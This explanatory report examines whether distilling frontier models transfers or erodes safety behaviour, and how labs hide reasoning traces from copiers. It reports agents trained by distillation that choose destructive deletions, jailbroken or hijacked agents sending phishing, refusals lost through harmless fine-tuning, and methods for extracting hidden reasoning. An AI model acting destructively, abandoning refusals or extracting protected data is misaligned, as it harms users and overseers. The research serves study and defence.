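Anthropic also says its own research found that distilled models could help with biological or cyber threats even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything. This is plausible, but Anthropic gives no figures. If the effect is large, blocking questions about hacking protects less than Zhipu's retreat from Fable suggests.

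Whether the student learns to refuse also depends on what the copier asks. If the copier never asked Claude for malware, the student isn't directly trained to refuse such requests, and its response to them can change only as a side effect of learning something else. If the copier did ask and Claude refused, the copier would probably discard the refusal along with other failed answers, since it has no value for training a coding model.

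*DART* (2026) describes a student model trained to judge when it is appropriate to treat demographic groups differently. The student learned its teacher's reasoning but not the implicit constraints that kept the teacher's answers inoffensive. The researchers then trained it further to repair its harmful answers. The repaired model was more accurate than the original student (68.84% against 38.98%) and less toxic, so a student can become more capable without becoming less safe.

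DeepSeek used reinforcement learning partly to make R1 harmless, but it used only supervised fine-tuning to distill R1 into six Qwen and Llama models. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Kaiwen Zhou and colleagues found that distillation made a 70-billion-parameter Llama model less safe than the safety-trained version it started from.

That Llama model was the only one of the six that started from a version with safety training for chat. DeepSeek built the other five on pretrained base models without such training, so if one of them answers a harmful question, distillation failed to add safety but didn't remove any. R1 was also a poor source of safe behaviour because it was much easier to misuse than the leading American models.

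### Losing refusals to harmless data

A student model that refuses harmful requests can become less likely to refuse them after further training, even if every training example is harmless. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found this in 2023 when they fine-tuned chat models on ordinary instruction datasets. An OpenAI model had written the examples in one of these datasets, Alpaca, so training on it was a form of output distillation. On a test of harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 0.3% of the time before training on Alpaca and 16.1% afterwards. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. A likely reason is that almost every question in these datasets is answered, so the model learns to answer too.

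*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a safe teacher prevents this. Each student was a small, safety-trained chat model, and its teacher was a larger model from the same family. The students trained on 15,000 everyday instructions, with half the training weight on the dataset's own answers and half on the teacher's full word probabilities. The researchers trained one version of each student with the markers that normally separate a user's turn from the model's and another on plain text, then tested both in the normal chat format.

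The table gives the share of harmful requests that each student complied with, on the benchmark where its safety fell most.

| Student | Benchmark | Before | After training in chat format | After training on plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 30.8% | 17.8% |

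Rates on other benchmarks changed much less. On AdvBench, for example, the Llama student's rate rose only from 3.0% to 5.0% in chat format. Training on plain text preserved more refusals but produced smaller gains in the students' ability to follow instructions.

Budathoki and colleagues blame the student's training format more than the teacher's, but their figures don't fit this very well. When only the Llama student used the chat format, its HarmBench rate was 13.4%, close to where it started. The rate was high only when both models used the same format, for reasons that are still unclear.

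These teachers gave their students more information than Claude gives anyone, and the students still became less safe. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) also found that training a student on a medical model's harmless answers made the student less safe. So developers who copy another model can weaken their own model's refusals without meaning to.

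But Qi and colleagues saw a similar loss when they trained on Dolly, a dataset that people wrote by hand. A lab that replaced Claude's answers with solutions from hired experts could have the same problem. This effect is a good reason to expect carelessly fine-tuned models to be less safe, but a weaker reason to single out models trained on another model's answers.

### Habits in unrelated text

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues told a small GPT model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers, then trained another copy of the same model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl over 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models.

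Some simple mathematics helps to explain this. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's training then changes its weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on some prompt respond to small changes in its weights. On that prompt, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one training step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

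$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T$$

The overlap between the two changes is then

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap can't be negative, so the student's weights never move against the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about. Imitating the teacher on numbers can therefore shift the student towards the teacher's animal preferences. If the models start with different weights, their matrices differ and the guarantee no longer holds. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version of this result, which is also limited to small steps.

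König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, studied the same effect with refusals. They weakened the refusals of two chat models by varying amounts and collected the models' answers to 1,000 harmless prompts. They then trained fresh copies of the same models on those answers. At the strongest setting, the Qwen teacher gave unsafe answers to 92% of 100 harmful prompts and its student to 60%. A control student, trained on answers from the intact teacher, gave unsafe answers to 6%, and the intact teacher itself to 4%. König and colleagues express the transfer as a ratio:

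$$\tau = \frac{60 - 6}{92 - 4} \approx 0.61$$

The student acquired about three-fifths of its teacher's loss of safety by training on answers to harmless questions. Llama 2 was more resistant. The student gave unsafe answers to 5% of the prompts when its teacher did so for 45%, and to 25% when its teacher did so for 94%.

König's control students lost almost no safety, unlike those of Budathoki and colleagues, probably because they trained on different kinds of text. König's students trained on answers from a copy of themselves, which would hardly change their weights, while Budathoki's students had to imitate a larger model and a dataset written by people. How far training moves a student from its original behaviour may matter more than whether the examples look harmless.

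Similar effects appear in agents that use tools. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama model to delete things too readily, then had it plan safe tasks such as reading files and writing reports. They removed every plan that mentioned deletion and trained a student model on the rest. When given ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

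Part of that increase came from the style of the training data, which taught the student to act at once. To measure this, Dang and colleagues trained a control student on plans from a teacher that preferred reversible actions, such as archiving a file. The control chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials. In another test, the agents could investigate before acting, and their actions had real effects in a simulated system. The biased student destroyed something in 33.9% of runs, compared with 11.2% for the control and 6.4% for the original model. Results varied widely between training runs. In the first test, three students that differed only in their random seed chose a destructive action first in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of trials.

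Dang and colleagues had another AI model check 1,200 of the filtered plans for any hint of destruction. The model removed one plan, and students trained on the rest were no safer on average.

Cautious habits may pass to students in the same way. On tasks where deletion was the right action, the control student took the reversible action 82.7% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the original model. However, the plans it was trained on still contained reversible actions, so it may have just imitated them.

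A Chinese lab that copies Claude usually starts from its own base model, so it matters how well such habits transfer between model families. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested this with a liking for cats, passed on through a million number sequences from a Qwen model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested it with the ability to count letters in words. Dang and colleagues also trained a Qwen student on their Llama teacher's plans.

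| Study | Student from the same starting model | Student from another family |
|---|---|---|
| *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* | Names cats in 57–80% of answers | Names cats in a few percent of answers |
| *Beyond Owls* | Gains 16.8 to 32.5 points in accuracy | Gains nothing |
| Dang and colleagues | Chooses destruction first in 35.5% of trials (1.2% before training) | Chooses it in 25.5% (16.2% before), though one run in three fell below the starting rate |

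Traits can transfer between models that don't share a starting point. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found some transfer under every pretraining condition it tested, including between small models of different sizes, which can't have the same starting weights. But *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that two variants of one OLMo model responded to each other's hidden signals in a way that models from different families did not. Earlier studies reviewed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* suggest that ordinary language carries traits between families more readily than numbers do. Copiers collect language and code, so experiments that use numbers may understate how much transfers to their models.

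None of these experiments tested the case that matters most for Anthropic's claim, in which a student that has never learned to refuse is trained on harmless answers from a safe teacher in another model family. Judging from the results so far, the student would probably gain little safety. Subliminal transfer matters more when a lab distils its own models, because the teacher and student may share a starting point.

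### Tests of released Chinese models

The main public evidence on models in use comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to bypass refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Malicious instructions were also, on average, 12 times as likely to divert agents built on that DeepSeek model from their task as agents built on the American models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

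By the following summer the results were less one-sided. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered the model that Zhipu released before GLM 5.3. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, though still much more often than the American ones. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack.

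GLM-5.2 did worse in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, refusing none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. SaferAI's results for GLM-5.2 may differ from CAISI's because the model mainly refuses requests that openly state bad intentions. CAISI's 30 hacking requests had a clearly malicious purpose, while an exploit task can look like a security researcher's ordinary work.

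CAISI's latest test, published in July 2026 with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covered Moonshot's Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from developing exploits or attacking simulated networks. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed a 32-step attack on a small corporate network with no active defenders. On average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Those models ran with their external safeguards switched off because the test was about ability, so the results don't compare how often each model refuses.

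The GLM-5.2 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. CAISI ran the American models with their developers' external safeguards and the Chinese models without any, as they would run on a user's own computer. This fairly compares what people can get from each model in practice, but a filter may have stopped some requests that the American models themselves would have answered.

### Why an unsafe model may have nothing to do with distillation

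Suppose tests show that a Chinese model helps with hacking and Claude doesn't. Even if the Chinese lab trained its model on Claude's answers, it may never have trained the model to refuse such requests. In that case the model would have been just as unsafe without Claude's answers.

Some Chinese developers may have given safety little attention. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and could find published safety results for only 31. Only nine had results published at or before launch. The companies may have run private tests, and a lab can train for safety without publishing anything, so these figures are only indirect evidence.

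DeepSeek clearly trained its models to avoid certain subjects. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably collected censor-friendly answers from Claude for this purpose. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. A lab that can train a model to avoid political subjects can also train it to refuse malware requests. If DeepSeek's models refuse few such requests, the company's priorities may explain this more than its use of Claude does.

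Differences between Chinese models support the same conclusion. GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than the other open-weight models CAISI tested, and it answered fewer sensitive biology questions than DeepSeek V4 Pro or Kimi K2.6. American companies or agencies have accused all three developers of large-scale copying, so copying alone can't explain why their models differ, though it could still have made each model less safe. No one can link GLM-5.2's behaviour to the Zhipu campaigns that Anthropic measured, because Zhipu released the model on 16 June 2026 and the measured period ran into July.

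### A comparison that would settle the question

The way to find out what copying does is to train the same student model several times and change only the data. Suppose researchers train three copies of a student on the same number of examples, in the same format, and keep a fourth untouched:

| Student | Training data |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | Harmless questions, answered by human experts |
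| C | The same questions, answered by Claude |
| D | As C, but with some examples replaced by harmful requests and Claude's refusals |

Student D has to *replace* harmless examples, because adding refusals on top would give it more data than student C. If $r$ is the share of harmful requests that a student refuses, the total change from A to D splits into three parts:

$$r_D - r_A = (r_B - r_A) + (r_C - r_B) + (r_D - r_C)$$

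Here $r_B - r_A$ is the effect of fine-tuning on harmless data that nobody copied, $r_C - r_B$ is the effect of having Claude write the answers, and $r_D - r_C$ is the added effect of keeping the refusals. The second term is the most relevant to policy, because a lab that lost access to Claude would probably pay experts to write the answers instead.

The researchers would need to run the whole comparison twice, once with a pretrained student that has had no safety training, to test whether it can learn safe behaviour from the data, and once with a student that already refuses harmful requests, to test whether its own safety survives. Each version would need several training runs, given how much Dang and colleagues' results varied.

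The tests should also count refusals of harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. They should include practical tasks as well as openly malicious questions, since GLM-5.2 behaved so differently on the two. All the students would have to run without external safeguards.

OpenAI has already made this kind of comparison for a different purpose. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares two models that had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, and differed only in the type of safety training. It also compares o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, two commercial models that differed in many other ways. CAISI's tests of Chinese and American models resemble this second comparison, which is more realistic but can't establish what caused the differences between models.

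Anthropic is in the best position to run the experiment on Claude. It could measure how often the student models in its own distillation research refuse requests, then publish the results. Sokhansanj wants CAISI to study the question, and CAISI could run the experiment with an open-weight student model and help from a willing American lab. Neither would have to reproduce a full Chinese training run.

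If student C refused about as often as student B, copying Claude would be no worse for safety than buying the data elsewhere. If student D refused far more often than student C, that would show that Claude's refusals can be copied and that the problem is copiers leaving them out. Anthropic's statement that safeguards don't transfer would then be too strong about safety training, though still correct about filters and account checks.

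### Passing on safety deliberately

Several recent methods teach refusals through distillation, which is good evidence that refusals can transfer when a developer wants them to. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that refused nearly everything, including almost all of 805 harmless instructions. The student learned from the teacher's refusals without becoming overcautious on the harmless instructions.

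A student that copies its teacher's judgement can also copy its mistakes. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) reports that, during preparation for a safety experiment, a Gemma teacher refused 32% of harmless requests while its student refused only 10%. Matching this teacher would have made the student less useful. After the researchers changed the prompt format, the teacher refused 12% and the student 19.5%, so the student could improve by copying the teacher. The training data combined harmful and harmless requests, some stated plainly and others disguised as jailbreaks, which forces a student to learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

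Training on short refusals may not be enough for models that reason before answering. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes DirectRefusal, a method that restored refusals by training on short stock replies but could substantially damage the model's reasoning. SafeChain instead uses long reasoning about safety from a stronger model. ThinkSafe has the student write its own explanations for refusing and keeps those that pass a safety check. If König's control students are a guide, training on text in the student's own style should disturb its other abilities less.

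A lab that distils its own models should therefore include refusals, safe reasoning, and harmless requests that look suspicious in the training data. It should probably mix these in throughout training or add them near the end, since later training on harmless data can weaken what the student learned earlier. It also needs to test the finished student on both ambiguous and obvious tasks, because good results for the teacher aren't enough, and Dang and colleagues' experiment suggests that checking the training data isn't either.

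A lab has much less influence over someone who copies its model without permission, because the copier chooses which answers to keep and can easily find and discard refusals. One possible improvement is OpenAI's safe-completion training, which teaches a model to give as much help as it safely can where it might otherwise refuse outright. A copier might keep such an answer because it looks like any other, and the model trained on it could then learn some of its caution, though nobody appears to have tested this.

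Even a distilled model that learned all of the original model's refusals might not keep them for long if its developer publishes the weights. CAISI notes that users who run such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist jailbreaks.

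## Hiding model reasoning, what it protects and what it costs

Developers can't stop copiers from discarding a model's refusals, but they can limit how much of its reasoning outsiders see. The Frontier Model Forum counts the copying of reasoning traces among the most urgent forms of distillation, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer show ordinary customers their models' full traces. Customers and safety researchers also found those traces useful, so hiding them is worthwhile only if it hurts copiers much more than everyone else.

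### From word probabilities to encrypted reasoning

Developers first cut back the word probabilities their APIs returned to stop people from extracting model weights, which is a different kind of copying from distillation. In March 2024, "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model," by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, showed that these probabilities could reveal some of the weights. A language model computes scores for tens of thousands of possible tokens from a much shorter list of internal numbers, so the scores follow patterns that depend on the layer that produced them. For under $20, the researchers recovered essentially the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models. They warned the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the method harder.

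This research had little to do with distillation, because one layer isn't a working copy of a model. But limiting access to word probabilities also makes it harder to train a student model on them, the method Hinton and colleagues used. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, that September, the API returned no word probabilities for it.

OpenAI also hid o1's reasoning trace and showed users a model-written summary instead. In its announcement, OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. It wanted to be able to read the trace for signs that the model was, for example, manipulating the user. This required leaving the model free to write anything in its trace, and OpenAI didn't want users to see the unfiltered text. It admitted that hiding the trace had disadvantages.

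Google at first let developers read the full reasoning of its early Gemini thinking models, and Anthropic did the same with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. DeepSeek had released R1 a month earlier with its reasoning fully visible, and OpenAI had since made its summaries more detailed. The industry seemed to be moving towards openness for a few months, but in May 2025 Google and Anthropic both switched to summaries. Anthropic said most of Claude 4's traces were short enough that it would still show them in full, and it let customers who needed the raw reasoning ask its sales team for access.

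Most large providers now encrypt the reasoning they send to customers. A model working on a long task needs its earlier reasoning to continue, but the provider may not want to store it. So the API gives the customer an encrypted block, which the customer's software sends back with the next request. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), encryption keeps the reasoning from competitors and limits the exposure of sensitive or harmful text. The paper's main finding is that outsiders could still recover some of the hidden reasoning, partly because most providers let a block work across conversations and models.

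OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes an operation that began in early July and aimed to extract its models' reasoning. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing that reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

### Preserved thinking

Anthropic responded to this kind of extraction with a set of API rules that it calls preserved thinking. Its name for the encrypted record of Claude's reasoning is a thinking block, and the rules limit where a block will work. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for customers, and Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* guide for developers describe three restrictions:

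- **Conversation.** A block must come back with the same instructions, tools and messages that preceded it. If a developer has changed any of them, the API returns an error. The developer can choose to have the API drop the block instead, and Claude then answers without that reasoning.
- **Model.** Each model can read only some other models' blocks. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, can't read reasoning from Claude Fable 5.1.
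- **Account.** Blocks from several recent models work only in the account that produced them or a linked one. This makes it harder for copiers to move their collected conversations to new accounts after a ban.

The conversation rule is the most disruptive. Anthropic introduced it for accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because the company saw the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. On Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the rule covers every API account.

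Editing the earlier part of a conversation is a common technique for copying a model, but many honest developers also do it to keep an agent running. An agent that works for hours accumulates more text than it can usefully handle, so its developer may replace older messages with a summary. Other developers insert reminders or change the agent's tools partway through a task. All of these developers now have to use Anthropic's approved methods or lose the reasoning. A developer who deletes a customer's password from the history must also delete all the reasoning that follows it. Dropping reasoning can make Claude use many more tokens, which the developer pays for.

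People who use Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code, don't have to change anything, so the burden falls on companies that build their own agents with Claude, some of which compete with Claude Code. Those companies also benefit, because an unchanged conversation is cheaper and faster to process, and the account rule protects private information if somebody leaks a transcript.

OpenAI has adopted a similar limit. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that when someone edits an earlier message, OpenAI's API automatically drops the reasoning that came after it. OpenAI also checks the text its models send to outside tools for leaked reasoning.

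The timing and target of these rules match what innovation economics predicts for a lab that fears copying. Anthropic measured large campaigns between May and July, several of which targeted reasoning, and introduced the conversation rule at the end of August. The rule covers discussions of malware and recipes alike, so a wish to hide harmful reasoning can't explain it. Anthropic's stated reason is that copies may lack its safeguards, which is both a safety concern and a commercial one. It is harder to say how much the fear of copying influenced OpenAI in 2024, because OpenAI gave other plausible reasons for hiding o1's traces.

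### What a copier loses without the trace

Anthropic has compared student models trained on full traces with students trained on summarised ones, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许超, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models try to fix 500 real software problems, a student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%. A student trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%, solving 43 fewer problems.

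Whether that is a large loss depends on how good the student was to begin with, a figure that 许 doesn't give. If it scored $b$ before training, summaries cost it this share of the improvement that full traces would have brought:

$$\frac{80.4 - 71.8}{80.4 - b}$$

Training on summaries instead of full traces would have removed about a fifth of the gain for a student that started at 40%, and more than four-fifths for one that started at 70%. A copier with a strong model of its own would be like the second student, so hiding the traces would deny it most of what it hoped to gain from Claude on this test.

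OpenAI ran a similar comparison on coding and defensive security tasks. According to O'Shei, student models trained on exact reasoning traces did better than those trained on high-level summaries, even after light reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, presents this as a cyber safety issue.

Both companies' results conflict with that of Kopiczko and colleagues, whose small student model did at least as well with summaries. Those summaries described each step of a task separately, so they may have kept more of the information that mattered. The student model also had to learn to operate simple apps, which probably takes less intricate reasoning than fixing a bug in a large program.

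Hiding the traces helps only if copiers can't extract them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, reports early evidence that its new measures had cut the data copiers collected by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same result as a 10- to 100-fold fall in extracted reasoning tokens. Anthropic can count only the extraction it notices, so these figures would miss any copier using an undiscovered method. The figures reflect account bans and automatic filters as well as the preserved thinking rules.

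In OpenAI's in-house tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded an average of 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). These results don't show how well the newer model would resist a method that OpenAI hasn't thought of.

Even a 0.2% success rate can yield a useful number of traces if copiers make enough attempts. If they made a million attempts of the kind OpenAI tested, they would obtain about 540,000 traces from the older model and 2,000 from the newer one. In the s1 study, training on only 1,000 traces greatly improved the student model's mathematics. Still, 2,000 traces wouldn't cover the range of subjects a lab wants from a frontier model, and OpenAI would have a good chance of noticing a million attempts.

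The 54.0% success rate matters more for judging the past. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, two years after it began hiding reasoning, and more than half of its own extraction attempts still worked. For much of that time, hiding the traces may have inconvenienced honest users without stopping determined copiers. Chinese labs' progress up to the summer of 2026 is also weak evidence on whether hiding works, because those labs may have had access to much of the hidden reasoning.

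### Rebuilding reasoning from the answers

Someone copying a model may not need its actual reasoning if they can get other text that teaches a student model equally well. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) tested this in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, using a method they call trace inversion. They used examples from an open model to train another model to write detailed reasoning that could lead from a question to a given answer. They then applied it to answers and summaries from GPT-5.4 mini, whose reasoning OpenAI hides, and trained student models on the reasoning it wrote.

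The table gives the scores of one student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after training on 10,000 examples of each kind. MATH500 contains competition mathematics problems, and JEEBench has science and mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

| Training data | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers | 19.8% | 1.6% |
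| Reasoning rebuilt with help from DeepSeek R1 | 76.0% | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek R1's own traces | 72.2% | 43.7% |
| Reasoning rebuilt with help from a weak open model | 73.2% | 31.6% |
| The weak open model's own traces | 63.2% | 19.7% |

Training on summaries badly hurt the student's performance, probably because it learned to describe a plan instead of working through the problem. One of GPT-5.4 mini's summaries, for a question about vectors, is mostly a description of what it is going to do, plus a stated wish to be clear. With the rebuilt traces, the student performed well above its starting point. In a separate test of how much data a copier would need, the score on MATH500 rose from 67.0% with 5,000 examples to 77.6% with 10,000 and 80.8% with 15,000. OpenAI charged $173.28 for 10,000 answers.

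However, a copier could come close to the table's best results without using OpenAI's models. DeepSeek R1 is about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini on these benchmarks, and anyone can read its traces. Training directly on those traces worked as well as copying GPT-5.4 mini on JEEBench and was a few points worse on MATH500.

The weak open model is a better stand-in for a lab that wants to copy a model it couldn't build itself. Its own traces made the student worse, but the traces it helped rebuild from GPT-5.4 mini's answers made the student slightly better than it was with no training. So the student did learn something from the hidden model, but its gains of 2 points on MATH500 and about 3 on JEEBench were small, given that GPT-5.4 mini scores above 85% on both.

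Zhang and colleagues also used R1 as the target, treating its traces as hidden so they could compare the rebuilt traces with the real ones. On JEEBench, R1's real traces raised the student's score from 28.3% to 43.7%, while traces that the weak model helped to rebuild raised it to 36.3%. Hiding the reasoning would therefore have cut the student's gain by about half in that experiment. On coding problems, the other student in the study, a Llama model, got worse even with R1's real traces, so these results don't show that rebuilt reasoning works for the programming tasks that Chinese labs collect most eagerly.

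### What happens after reinforcement learning

All of these experiments tested the student soon after it had trained on the copied text, or after only a little further training. A serious lab would then train the student further with reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that tests of defences should include this step.

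The researchers trained a small Llama base model on reasoning from an open teacher whose full traces they could see. One version of the student learned from the full traces, and another learned from reasoning that a weak model had reconstructed from summaries and answers. The second student was behind at first, but after reinforcement learning the two did about equally well on hard mathematics problems, and both beat a student trained with reinforcement learning alone. The researchers repeated the experiment with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For Claude and GPT, students trained on reconstructed reasoning again did about as well after reinforcement learning as students trained on the real traces. The researchers had no real traces from Gemini to compare.

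Copied text mainly has to get reinforcement learning started, and a little probability shows why rough copies can be good enough for that. If a student solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a student solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, it has about a 2.5% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so reinforcement learning will usually have nothing to reward. If copied reasoning raises its success rate to one in 200, that chance rises to about 72%. The student still fails almost every attempt, so an accuracy test would miss the improvement. Javaheri and colleagues found this pattern in their own models, where distillation increased the number of problems a student could solve given many attempts more than reinforcement learning did.

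For a lab in this position, reconstructing hidden traces costs little compared with reinforcement learning, so the developer would gain little lead time by hiding them.

OpenAI's finding that full traces kept their advantage after light reinforcement learning seems to contradict this, but the two experiments differed in several ways. OpenAI used coding and security tasks, while Javaheri's team used only mathematics. OpenAI's student models apparently learned directly from the summaries, while Javaheri's learned from summaries that another model had expanded, and the trace inversion results show how much that expansion can matter. More reinforcement learning might also have closed the gap OpenAI saw.

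The students in Javaheri's reinforcement learning experiments had at most 3 billion weights, and the commercial teachers weren't their companies' strongest models. A frontier lab's student is far larger and already solves most problems of this kind, so it would copy a teacher to learn things that may be harder to reconstruct from a summary. Anthropic's 8.6-point gap on software problems is probably a better estimate of how much hiding Claude's reasoning hinders a competent rival in the short run, though Javaheri's results give good reason to doubt that the whole gap would last.

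Javaheri and colleagues see some value in summaries, which can keep a model from revealing passwords it memorised in training and which make copiers do extra work. But they doubt that any change to individual responses can stop distillation without making the product worse. For example, a mathematician who asks for the steps of a proof needs the same steps as someone who wants to train a model on them.

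### Reasoning written to be hard to learn from

A developer could also show its model's reasoning but alter the wording so that students learn badly from it. Savani and colleagues proposed a way to do this, called antidistillation sampling. At each step, the teacher picks token $v$ with a probability proportional to

$$p_{\text{teacher}}(v \mid h)^{1/\tau}\, e^{\lambda \Delta(v)}$$

Here $h$ is the text so far and $\tau$ is the temperature. $\Delta(v)$ measures how much training on $v$ would harm a student, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the developer gives to causing that harm. When $\lambda = 0$, the teacher writes normally.

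The developer doesn't know what student a copier will use, so it estimates the harm on a stand-in model with weights $\theta$. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the stand-in's loss on some test, such as a set of mathematics problems. A small training step on $v$ moves the weights in the direction $\nabla \log p_\theta(v \mid h)$, so the loss changes at the rate

$$\Delta(v) = \nabla \ell(\theta) \cdot \nabla \log p_\theta(v \mid h)$$

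Computing this separately for every token in the vocabulary, at every step, would be hopelessly slow. Savani and colleagues noticed that the same product also describes how the probability of $v$ changes when the weights move in the direction that increases the loss. That gives a cheap approximation for a small number $\epsilon$:

$$\Delta(v) \approx \frac{\log p_{\theta + \epsilon\nabla\ell(\theta)}(v \mid h) - \log p_\theta(v \mid h)}{\epsilon}$$

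The developer therefore needs only two fixed models, the stand-in and a slightly damaged version of it. The tokens that would harm a student are those to which the damaged version assigns a higher probability than the stand-in does.

Suppose the teacher, at a temperature of 1, would write "so" with probability 0.6 and "but" with probability 0.4. If $\lambda\Delta$ is 0 for "so" and 1 for "but", the new probabilities are about 0.36 and 0.64. The teacher now usually writes the word that was originally slightly less likely, and the effects of such changes accumulate over the thousands of word choices in a long trace.

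In Savani and colleagues' original tests, the defence worked on a student from a different model family than the stand-in. Raising the teacher's temperature enough to make the student worse than if it had never seen the traces would have reduced the teacher's accuracy to 20%. Antidistillation sampling achieved the same effect while keeping the teacher's accuracy at 70%. Even so, few customers would pay for a model that its developer had deliberately made less accurate.

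Javaheri and colleagues tested the method again, this time adding reinforcement learning after distillation. They used three strengths, which lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% in relative terms. Right after distillation, students trained on the altered traces did worse than a student trained on normal ones. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings had almost caught up, and they did better than a student that had never seen traces. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, but it also made the teacher too inaccurate to be worth copying or using.

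Altered traces are also easy to spot. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the method's effects that includes the words "fiber fiber Aldo drinks fiber". A copier could filter out such text, while a customer would wonder what was wrong with the model. This later paper, which Savani co-wrote, proposes changing only a few important sentences, such as those that set out a plan or express self-doubt. It proves that, when a defence adds random noise at $k$ positions, an upper bound on how far the text's probabilities drift from normal grows in proportion to $k$. Fewer changes should therefore be harder to detect. The paper's method, TraceGuard, made student models perform worse while keeping the traces readable.

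But a more convincing alteration makes the trace less trustworthy for everyone. A customer trying to learn why an agent failed may find a mistake that the developer added to the trace, so an honest summary would be better for diagnosis.

### What users can no longer check

Developers have complained when companies have hidden more of their models' reasoning. When OpenAI released o1, the programmer Simon Willison objected that hiding important details of how the model handled a prompt was a step backwards for anyone building software on it. When Google replaced Gemini's reasoning traces with summaries in 2025, developers on its forum complained that they could no longer work out why a prompt had failed. Some had been reading the traces to find exactly which instruction the model had misinterpreted.

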